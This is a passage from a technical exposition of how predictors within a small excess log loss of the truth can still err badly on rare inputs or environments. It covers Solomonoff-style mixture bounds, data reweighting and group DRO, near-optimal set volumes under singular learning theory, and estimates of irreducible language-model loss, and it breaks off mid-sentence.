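The mixture learns quickly in any environment μ with positive weight. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(μ)μ(x) for every x. The logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most ln(1/w), and so is its average, KL(μ||ξ), however long the sequence is. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, converts this into a limit on the total expected squared error:

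Σ E Σ (μ(a|past) − ξ(a|past))² ≤ ln(1/w)

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols a. If w is one in a million, the limit is 13.8, even for an endless sequence. With two possible symbols, the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most 691.

The guarantee does not cover environments with zero weight, and some restriction on the environments is unavoidable. As Ryabko explains, for any predictor there is a sequence in which each symbol is the one the predictor gave the lower probability, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5.

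Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, restricts approximate Bayesian predictors very little in environments with low prior weight. It uses a mixture of all computable environments, each with a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most about 693.

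No computer can calculate this mixture exactly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats this, and the difficulty of approximating the mixture, as the method's main problem. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) tries to approximate the mixture by training neural networks on the output of universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program.

### What an excess of η bits allows

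Li and Teng ask how much of the classical guarantee an approximate predictor keeps. Let η be KL(ξ||ρ), the excess log loss of a trained predictor ρ on sequences drawn from the mixture. They measure it in bits, and it covers the whole sequence, not one symbol. Their Theorem 1 limits the expected total squared error of ρ in an environment of weight w to about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The total is still finite, so the forecasts eventually approach the truth in every environment with positive weight. But η/w can be enormous.

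It arises in the same way as the ε/m bound for rare inputs. On sequences drawn from the mixture, the total squared gap between ξ and ρ is at most (ln 2)η. A past that has probability μ(x) in the environment has probability at least wμ(x) in the mixture, so the gap after that past can count up to 1/w times as much in the environment. The mixture's own error there is at most ln(1/w). Combining the two errors with the triangle inequality gives a slightly sharper limit:

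(√ln(1/w) + √((ln 2)η/w))²

Li and Teng show that the η/w term is unavoidable by building predictors that reach it. Suppose a million climates have equal prior weight. In one of them, the record starts with a run of wet and dry days that no other climate produces, and then it rains every second day forever. After the opening run, the exact mixture puts all its weight on this climate and forecasts every day correctly.

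Now let ρ copy the mixture everywhere, except that it forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain on each of the 10,000 days after that opening. Each of these forecasts has an excess loss of 1 bit if the opening occurs, which has probability one in a million. The expected excess loss is therefore 0.000001 bits per forecast, or 0.01 bits in total. With η = 0.01, ρ can give 27 years of uninformative forecasts in a perfectly predictable climate.

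Each uninformative forecast has a squared error of 0.5 (0.25 for wet and 0.25 for dry), so the total is at least 5,000. The exact mixture's total is at most 13.8, and the sharper limit for ρ is about 7,600.

The forecasts could also be confidently wrong. Giving the true outcome a probability of only 1 per cent incurs a loss of 6.6 bits a day, so the same 0.01 bits allow about 1,500 days of reversed forecasts.

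For the construction to match the bound in general, the opening must be about as improbable in the mixture as the environment itself. Theorem 3 proves that Solomonoff's mixture contains infinitely many such environments. There are 2^m strings that consist of m ones, a zero and then any m binary digits, so at least one of them has no program shorter than m bits. Such a string has a low probability in the mixture, of order 2^(−K), and an environment that prints the string followed by endless zeros needs a program only slightly longer than the string's own. In that environment, the total error of an approximate predictor can be of order η × 2^K. For a 100-bit program, 2^K is about 10³⁰.

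### Averages over environments

The same predictor does almost as well as ξ on average. By Theorem 4, if environments occur with probabilities equal to their prior weights, replacing ξ with ρ adds at most (ln 2)η to the average total squared error, which is 0.0069 for η = 0.01. The 27 years of bad forecasts add 5,000 to the total squared error in one climate out of a million, or 0.005 on average.

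The proof uses the exact identity that the average squared error of ρ equals that of the mixture ξ plus the squared gap between ξ and ρ. The expected divergence of any forecast splits around the posterior predictive in the same way. Averaging the limits from Theorem 1 would give a much looser limit. With a million equally weighted climates, η/w is 10,000 in each, and so is the average. The predictor can reach that error in any one climate but not in all of them, because they share the same 0.01 bits.

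The result holds for squared error and KL divergence but fails for squared Hellinger distance, because the mixture doesn't minimise that distance on average. Li and Teng give an example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two deterministic sequences, where the best first forecast under squared Hellinger distance is 0.9 instead of the mixture's 0.75.

They suggest that the contrast between the average and the worst case helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks but can fail badly on unusual tasks. It would also fit earlier findings about distillation, in which a student model trained to imitate a teacher matches it on average but does worse on rare classes.

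Theorem 5 covers everything in between. Suppose that the weights in testing differ from those in training, but no environment is more than C times as common in testing. The average squared error of ρ then exceeds that of the best predictor for the test weights by at most

(√ln C + √((ln 2)Cη))²

which is of order log C + Cη. The log C part is there even for the exact mixture, which starts with the wrong prior. The Cη part is the cost of approximation, and with η = 0.01 bits it overtakes log₂ C when C is about 1,000. If C is 1, the theorem gives the average result again. If testing uses a single environment, C is 1/w and the formula is the same as the sharper limit above.

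In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma and Wang (2025) prove a related result for transformers pretrained on tasks of mixed difficulty. These transformers learn from examples in their input at the best possible rate for every test distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the training distribution. A bound on chi-squared divergence limits the average ratio of test weight to training weight over the test cases, while C limits the largest ratio.

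C can be large even when the tests are not unusual. Solomonoff's weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Li and Teng show that if switching languages changes the length of every shortest program by at most c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. For c = 10, that is about a million.

### Giving important cases a larger training share

For tests drawn from a family of environments in their usual proportions, C is one divided by the family's total weight. A designer can raise that weight. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from the family and the rest from the original mixture, a predictor within η bits of the new mixture has an extra error on the family of order

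log(1/λ) + η/λ

however rare the family was before. Elsewhere the bound becomes log(1/(1−λ)) + η/(1−λ). The table applies the exact formula to the climate with the rare opening, with η = 0.01.

| Training share λ | Limit on extra squared error in that climate | Limit on average extra squared error on the original mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (unchanged) | 7,600 | 0.0069 |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 0.034 |
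| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 1 per cent. At that share, an excess loss of 0.01 bits allows only one uninformative forecast after the opening, instead of 10,000. The near-optimal set therefore no longer includes any predictor that gives even odds in that environment for years.

The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a particular kind of data. If they use only the new data, λ is 1 and the bound for the original mixture is infinite, so there is no guarantee. Replaying some of the old data restores the guarantee. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found that as little as 1 per cent of pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture was enough to prevent forgetting.

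### Reaching the stated accuracy

These bounds require the predictor to be within η bits of the new mixture, but they don't guarantee that it will be. Limited training data is one reason it might not be. A learned predictor can have an infinite KL divergence, so for this case Li and Teng instead assume a small squared gap from the mixture. They show that the part of the expected gap due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. In their proof, however, the rate is proportional to the square of the rarest sequence's probability, so the decline may begin only at impractically large sample sizes.

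In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how close trained transformers come to an exact mixture. They generated sequences from artificial sources with up to 64 symbols, for which they could calculate the mixture's forecasts. When part of the structure was hidden, their largest models were within 0.01 bits per token of the mixture.

That is very close for a single forecast, but η is summed over the whole sequence. A gap of 0.01 bits per token adds up to about 10 bits over 1,024 tokens. For a family with a 1 per cent training share, the formula then allows a total squared error of about 810. On a binary sequence of that length, a predictor that always gave even odds would have a total squared error of at most 512. The worst-case bound therefore guarantees nothing useful for such a family at the accuracy of a good trained network.

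The transformers behaved much better than the worst case when Feder and Urbanke tested them on a source from outside the training family. They scrambled the labels of the symbols in a way that neither the network nor the exact mixture could represent. After 1,024 tokens, the exact mixture's loss was 2.299 bits per token above that of a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer's was 2.309. Almost all of the transformer's extra loss came from the training prior, not from poor approximation. (These were small models, with at most 26 million parameters, and nobody had searched for openings that would make them fail.)

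Limited capacity is harder to overcome, because a model may reach its lowest overall loss by ignoring the rare data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into web text. With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost nothing when the biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of the training text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 per cent. Training longer barely helped, and at a 20 per cent share accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

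Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Until the biographies are frequent enough, or the model is large enough, it gains more from using its capacity on common patterns in web text. Similar thresholds appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For a fixed number of biographies, larger models needed biographies to make up a smaller share of the training data. Training on a random subset of the biographies also helped, as did adding more compact versions of them, because each fact then appeared more often.

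### Worst-group training

Raising λ requires knowing which cases matter and choosing a share for each. Worst-group training chooses the shares automatically. The usual version, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest average loss in any group by raising the weight of groups whose loss is currently high. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to reasoning problems grouped by difficulty.

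Li and Teng propose a version for sequence prediction that minimises the largest excess loss in any category. If the excess in category j is at most ηⱼ bits, the extra squared error in that category is at most (ln 2)ηⱼ, without dividing by the category's weight. The predictor needs category labels only during training. The largest excess usually can't reach zero, because the predictor needs time to recognise the category of an unlabelled sequence. However, a mixture that weights g categories equally has an excess of at most log₂ g bits in each, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 categories.

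The objective uses excess loss rather than total loss, which matters because a group of fair coin flips has a loss of at least 0.693 nats however good the predictor is. A method that used total loss would keep giving that group weight even when the predictor had nothing left to learn from it. DoReMi, a method for choosing the mixture of pretraining data, also uses excess loss. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi's weights can oscillate so much in a single pass over the data that finding a stable mixture takes a prohibitive amount of compute.

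*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and that one existing remedy discards some of the samples with the highest loss. But those samples may be the ones that matter to someone worried about rare disasters.

Worst-group training still requires someone to define the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling with different groupings of the same image and text datasets. Some groupings made the results fairer, while others lowered accuracy on the worst group and widened the gap between the worst and best groups. Worst-group training would help the flood service after dam failures only if someone had already defined dam failures as a group.

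Li and Teng also describe a training loss that needs no groups. It averages the pth power of each sequence's log loss, with p at least 2, so that very large losses count for more. The η/w in the bound becomes (η/w)^(1/p), but the bound gains an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. With p = 2, a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100, although η now measures excess in the new loss. However, this loss isn't proper. Minimising it protects rare sequences by exaggerating how probable they are. If one sequence has a true probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1, the forecasts that minimise the squared log loss are about 0.71 and 0.29.

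### Reweighting in large networks

Weighting the loss has often worked poorly in networks large enough to fit every training example. Once the loss on each example is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 10 changes little.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two classes and 10 each of two others. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare classes, it learned all the distinctions by step 70. In a simplified model of such a network, they show that both kinds of training reach the same solution and the weights change only the order of learning, so reweighting helps only if training stops early.

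Evidence from larger comparisons is mixed. *Contextures* (2025) describes a large empirical study in which researchers found that reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. They attributed earlier positive results to poorly tuned baselines. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites work in which larger models responded less to the weights than smaller ones.

Group DRO does better in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), where it noticeably improved average accuracy across groups on most datasets but needed more computation than ordinary training. On one artificial dataset, the original models misclassified nearly all of the minority group. Group DRO corrected about half of those errors but lowered accuracy on the majority. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025)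 got better worst-group results than group DRO with fewer group labels, and concludes that training the whole network on weighted data may not always be necessary.

Language models in pretraining, by contrast, usually see most of their web text no more than once and never fit it perfectly, so the shares of different data still affect the model that training produces. New examples of a rare case also add information, which a larger weight on the same 10 examples can't do. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that making 1 to 5 per cent of the pretraining text domain-specific, then fine-tuning on the same domain data, consistently beat fine-tuning alone in chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model family, reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score improved after the share of Arabic, English web and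 mathematical text was raised late in training.

Such gains are averages over a whole domain, and a rare case within the domain is still only a small part of it. If mathematical text makes up 5 per cent of training and one proof technique appears in a ten-thousandth of that text, the technique's share of training is 0.000005.

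## The volume of the near-optimal set

The bounds so far describe the most extreme predictors that an excess loss of ε allows. A predictor that gives 27 years of useless forecasts after a rare opening belongs to the near-optimal set, but perhaps very few members are like it. How most members behave depends on the shape and volume of the set.

### An ellipsoid around the truth

Suppose every outcome has a positive true probability, and write the forecast as qᵢ = pᵢ + vᵢ, where the changes vᵢ on each input sum to zero. KL divergence and its slope are both zero at the truth, so for small changes KL is about half the curvature found earlier, Σ vᵢ²/pᵢ. Averaging over inputs gives

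excess loss ≈ ½ Σ D(x) Σ vᵢ²/pᵢ

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over outcomes. The predictors for which this is at most ε fill an ellipsoid centred on the truth. With n inputs and k outcomes each, it has n(k−1) dimensions, because the last probability on each input follows from the others.

To find its width, let one forecast probability qᵢ move on one input, with the other outcomes absorbing the change in proportion to their own probabilities, and keep every other input exactly right. The excess on that input can then reach ε/D(x), so the earlier limit for a single forecast, about √(2p(1−p)ε), applies with ε/D(x) in place of ε. The half-width is

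√(2εpᵢ(1−pᵢ)/D(x)), or about √(2εpᵢ/D(x)) when pᵢ is small

Changing qᵢ by v changes log qᵢ by about v/pᵢ, so the half-width in log-probability is about √(2ε/(pᵢD(x))). The table shows values from the full formulas for yes-or-no questions with ε = 0.000001.

| Frequency of the input | True probability | Half-width in probability | Half-width in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0071 | 0.014 |
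| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.4 |

Making the input 100 times rarer makes the ellipsoid ten times longer in both probability and log-probability. A rarer outcome also makes it longer in log-probability, but shorter in probability.

The approximation is inaccurate in the last row, where it allows a forecast 0.014 below a true probability of 0.01, which would be negative. The exact limits there are 0.0016 and 0.031. The quadratic formula is reliable across the whole width only when ε is well below pᵢD(x) for every outcome.

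### How the volume shrinks with ε

On a single input, the ellipsoid has k−1 dimensions and its width in each is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^((k−1)/2).

The exponent of ε doubles to k−1 when one outcome is certain. The forecast must then give that outcome a probability of at least e^(−ε), which leaves at most about ε of probability to divide in any way among the other k−1 outcomes, so the set's volume is about ε^(k−1)/(k−1)!. With three outcomes, reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the set by a factor of 100 if all three are possible, and by a factor of 10,000 if one is certain. In general, each possible outcome after the first adds ½ to the exponent, and each impossible outcome adds 1.

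When the answer is certain, the near-optimal set is smaller in probability than when the answer is uncertain, but it has infinite volume in log-odds. For example, if "yes" is certain and ε is 0.001, every forecast with log-odds above 6.9 is near-optimal.

### What a typical member looks like

Take a million yes-or-no questions, none with a certain answer. The volume is proportional to ε^500,000, so predictors with an excess below 0.9999ε make up only 0.9999^500,000 of the set, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Practically all of the volume lies in a thin outer shell where the excess is almost exactly ε. (Bengio and colleagues call a set of predictors with nearly equal training loss a loss band, and their safety theorem depends on what share of each band is dangerous.)

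Now draw a predictor uniformly from that shell. For each question, define

w(x) = v(x) × √(D(x)/(2p(1−p)ε))

so that w(x)² is that question's share of the excess loss. This rescaling turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1. It multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so a uniform draw stays uniform. On the surface of a ball no direction is special, and the n shares add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/n. The expected excess loss on question x is therefore

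ε/(nD(x))

It grows in inverse proportion to the question's frequency. The typical error in probability, √(2p(1−p)ε/(nD(x))), grows with the inverse square root.

If n is a million, ε is 0.001 and the odds are even, a question with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ has an expected excess of 0.0001 nats and a typical error of 0.007. At a frequency of 10⁻⁷, the expected excess is 0.01 nats and the typical error is 0.07. The worst-case limit for the rarer question, ε/m, is 10,000 nats, a million times its expected excess. The chance that any given question accounts for more than a thousandth of the total excess is below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

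Equal sharing also gives rare questions, as a group, a higher average excess loss per input. Suppose 90 per cent of the distinct questions are rare and together make up 10 per cent of the inputs. These questions account for 90 per cent of the excess loss, so the average excess is 9ε on a rare input, compared with 0.11ε on a common one.

If every answer is certain, the set is a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of an ellipsoid, but the same symmetry gives each question an equal share of the excess loss. The missing probability on a question is then about ε/(nD(x)), so the error in probability is itself inversely proportional to the question's frequency.

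These formulas fail for the rarest questions. At a frequency of 10⁻⁹, the formula for even odds gives a typical error of 0.71, but no error there can exceed 0.5. Far below that frequency, the loss hardly restricts the forecast, so a uniform draw is equally likely to give any probability between 0 and 1. The expected excess loss levels off at 0.31 nats if the truth is 0.5 and at 1 nat if the answer is certain. A typical member of the set is therefore badly wrong on nearly all sufficiently rare questions, without being specially constructed to be.

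That conclusion assumes that the forecast on each question can vary independently of the others, as in a lookup table. A neural network computes all its forecasts from the same weights, and training searches over those weights, so it can't change one forecast without affecting others.

### Counting weights instead of predictors

Many settings of a network's weights give the same predictor. For example, swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the predictor. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect. A predictor's share of weight space can therefore be very different from its share of the ellipsoid.

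Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of good weights shrinks with ε. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state its central result. In a bounded region of weight space, if the excess loss is an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its Taylor series near every point), then for small ε

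volume ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the set is an ellipsoid again and λ = d/2. Redundant weights lower λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes λ as a weighted count of directions. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and an unused one adds nothing.

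A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, between 0 and 1, and its excess loss is (uv)². The excess loss is zero if either weight is zero, whatever the other weight is. The good region is uv ≤ √ε, and its area is √ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. With ε = 0.0001, it covers 5.6 per cent of the square. If the excess loss were u² + v² instead, λ would be 1 and the good region would cover 0.008 per cent.

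Urdshals and colleagues assume that every predictor in the model keeps all probabilities above a fixed floor. Without a floor, the power law can fail when the answer is certain. Suppose the answer is always "yes" and the model has a single weight w, which is the log-odds it gives to "yes". The excess is then about e^(−w), so it is below ε when w is above about ln(1/ε), a region of infinite length. If w is instead drawn from a standard normal distribution, the chance of landing in that region is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² for ε = 0.001 and 10⁻⁴³ for ε = 0.000001. As ε shrinks, this chance falls faster than any fixed power of ε.

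The learning coefficient also affects which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. After n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights with an excess of roughly 1/n or less, which have a volume of order n^(−λ). Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the resulting trade-off. The negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is, up to smaller terms and a constant shared by all regions,

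n × loss + λ × ln n

If a simple solution has a loss 0.001 nats higher than a complex one but a λ lower by 10, the posterior favours the simple one until n reaches about 117,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be a misaligned one. They also note that gradient training may not find the weights the posterior favours, although the theory has been a useful guide to how networks develop.

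### Measuring volumes in trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely a random initialisation is to land near a trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small open language model, they counted an initialisation as near if its predictions stayed within an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the trained model's. The estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 factors of ten for each of the model's 31 million weights.

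The method picks random directions in weight space, measures how far the weights can move in each before the divergence passes the cutoff, and combines these distances into a volume. It weights the volume by the initialisation distribution because the unweighted volume can be infinite. For example, in a network trained on handwritten digits, some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could change by any amount without affecting the divergence.

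Such estimates are too low, often by millions of orders of magnitude. A random direction mixes steep directions with flat ones, and the steep ones determine where it hits the boundary. Suppose half the directions have width 1 and half have width 0.01. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the widths, 0.1, but a typical random direction reaches only 0.014, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 7 per dimension. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flat directions more often, though they don't know how close the improved estimates are to the truth. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives another reason for underestimation, which is that the distances cover only weights reachable in a straight line from the trained network.

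When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff ε, the volume scaled roughly as ε^(d/2), as it would if no direction were flat. Singular learning theory predicts a smaller exponent. They suggest that the difference comes from using KL instead of training loss, or from the initialisation distribution, which limits how much flat directions count. The sampling could also explain it, because the distance to the cutoff along almost any random direction scales as √ε as long as some directions are steep. The estimate can therefore scale as ε^(d/2) even if many directions are flat.

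Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers on the same data, but also trained one of them to do badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss. The one that generalised badly ended with the smaller volume, although its volume had been larger for much of training.

Other researchers estimate λ instead, using a result much like equal sharing. If we sample weights near a trained network with probability proportional to e^(−τ × excess), each quadratic direction adds 1/(2τ) to the average excess and each fourth-power direction adds 1/(4τ). When τ is large, τ times the average excess therefore gives λ.

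Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and compared the results with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). The rounding test's tolerance of 0.5 nats is 500 times the ε of 0.001 used above. The true λ of these models is unknown, and the estimates depend on the sampler's settings. *From Global to Local* (2025) proposes testing samplers on deep linear networks, one of the few cases where theory gives the correct λ.

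Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem with Pythia-1B. Under the standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the settings were strict enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the sampler's prior. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore describe a region far wider than the near-optimal set. Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, and measured the curvature around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training. On a bracket-matching task, when a component's curvature changed, the effect of removing that component on the predictions tended to change too (a median rank correlation of 0.51), though much of this was a trend shared by the whole model.

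None of these volumes shows how a typical good set of weights behaves on new inputs. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied this in image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Such a network has finitely many settings, but with 76,000 to 152,000 weights there are far too many to list. They estimated how many of the settings that classify every training image correctly reach each test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids test accuracies it has already visited often.

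Nearly all of those settings had close to the same test accuracy, so "typical" has a clear meaning. Networks trained by gradient descent generalised better than the typical setting, but their advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600. The typical setting is therefore a poor guide to what training produces when there is little data, but it becomes a better one as data increases, at least in these small classifiers, where the criterion was perfect training accuracy rather than low log loss.

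### Similar forecasts, different internals

Two networks can also make nearly the same forecasts from different internal representations. In many models, including most language models, the last layer turns an input x into an embedding vector f(x) and gives each possible answer y a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models have embeddings with the same number of dimensions and make exactly the same forecasts, under mild conditions a linear transformation converts one model's embeddings into the other's.

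Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this fails for forecasts that are merely close in KL divergence. They construct a second model from the first by shuffling the vectors among the answers, then moving the embeddings so that each input keeps the same most likely answer. As the answer vectors get longer, both models give that answer a probability closer to 1, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The second most likely answer still differs between the models. In one series of examples, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

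Embeddings determine log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities of rare outcomes can again vary widely with little effect on log loss. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of an image that is clearly a cat or a dog, where models can differ in the tiny probabilities they assign to "spaceship" and "chair" with almost no increase in loss.

They also trained image classifiers repeatedly and found a pair with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 whose embeddings had a correlation of only 0.55. Models with nearly equal loss can therefore have different embeddings. But the KL divergence between the pair's forecasts was about 1.1 nats, so this result doesn't test what happens when forecasts nearly agree. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

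In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measured the distance between models by the average squared difference in their logits (the scores f(x)·g(y)). A small logit distance does guarantee similar embeddings. KL divergence limits it only if every probability is at least some τ:

squared logit distance ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL

A model with 50,000 possible tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 0.00002 or less, so the factor is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 nats then allows a squared logit distance of 23,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the dependence on 1/τ can't be improved much.

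They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher that recognised birds and whose embeddings encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained on KL divergence recognised the species well, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their embeddings only slightly more often than chance. Students trained on logit distance preserved much more of this information. These students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the bird experiment doesn't compare students with equally good forecasts. The same pattern appeared on a standard set of 100 image classes, where the two kinds of student had similar accuracy (48 and 49 per cent) but their correlations with the teacher were 0.52 and 0.77.

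## How trained models with nearly equal loss differ

The earlier bounds describe how far predictors with a given excess loss can differ, but finding out how far trained models actually differ requires experiments. The difference depends partly on the models' excess loss, which nobody can measure directly because the entropy of human text is unknown.

### Estimating the excess loss

Researchers estimate the entropy by training models of many sizes and extrapolating. The usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), is

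L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which the model would approach with unlimited parameters and data. If the formula holds at every scale, E is the entropy and the other two terms add up to the excess loss.

The best-known fit comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model, which put E at 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, fitted the same formula and got 1.82. It traced the difference mainly to the original study's optimiser stopping too early. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two fits predict similar total losses of 1.92 and 1.97 nats per token, but the excess over E is 0.23 in the original fit and 0.16 in the refit.

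Disagreements about the irreducible loss, E, are hard to avoid. According to *Skaling* (2026), most training runs constrain E poorly, and the other coefficients compensate for any error in it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent fits, each based on 128 small training runs. The fits agreed well near the data but gave very different estimates of E.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, attribute the problem to a lack of strong convexity, here in the loss used to fit the curve. In four published sets of training runs, they looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard method. These curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that range came from imperfect optimisation, but on artificial data, the estimates from two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit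 still differed by a factor of 75.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the newest estimate in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They fitted a single floor to five families of models tested on web text from August 2026. They measured loss per byte (roughly one character of English) because different models divide text into different tokens. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss any of their models achieved, since the entropy can't be higher than that.

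At about 4.8 bytes per token, these floors imply the following excess losses in nats per token.

| Model | Floor of 0.260 | Floor of 0.317 | Floor of 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.57 | 1.30 | 1.22 |

At the best-fitting floor, even the strongest of these models has an excess about 80 times the ε of 0.001 used in many of the earlier examples. Pinsker's inequality then allows an average total variation of 0.2 per token. Over 1,000 tokens the excess adds up to about 79 nats, at which point the bound on underrated responses guarantees nothing for any practical number of draws. (Some of this excess may reflect events after the models were trained, which they had no way to learn about.)

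Little of the excess seems to come from forecasts that are systematically too confident or too cautious. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues corrected the forecasts of 45 public models using only the forecasts themselves, and the loss fell by less than 0.34 per cent. Most of the excess therefore appears to come from information in the text that the models fail to use, as the dam-blind predictor fails to use the dam sensors. A more flexible correction might lower the loss further.

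It isn't clear that the loss has a single floor. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how the loss of four models changed as they saw more of the preceding text. On English web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. This is consistent with an old conjecture that the uncertainty per character falls to zero as the context grows, although the loss on poems seemed to approach a plateau. The true probabilities depend on how much of the text the predictor can see, so an excess loss is only meaningful for a stated context length.

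*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted curves to losses of this kind and estimated that the loss on C4, a collection of web text, levels off at between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a loss of 0.60 bits per byte for GLM-4.5-Base on passages from C4. Unless that model had memorised the passages, these estimates probably reflect the limits of the models more than those of the text.

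### Rashomon sets and a measure of disagreement

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as every model in a class whose loss on the data is within ε of the best model's. The near-optimal set is similar, but it compares models with the truth instead of with the best model in the class. If every model in the class is poor, a model can belong to the Rashomon set without being near-optimal.

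The same paper uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the good models that a training procedure actually produced. The full Rashomon set can contain much stranger models. For example, *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) constructs a pair of forecasters that training might never produce. They have identical loss and are exactly right on every entry except one, where they make large errors in opposite directions.

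Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a measure of disagreement that they can calculate for each input separately. Given forecasts q₁ to q_S from S models, take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and add up the results:

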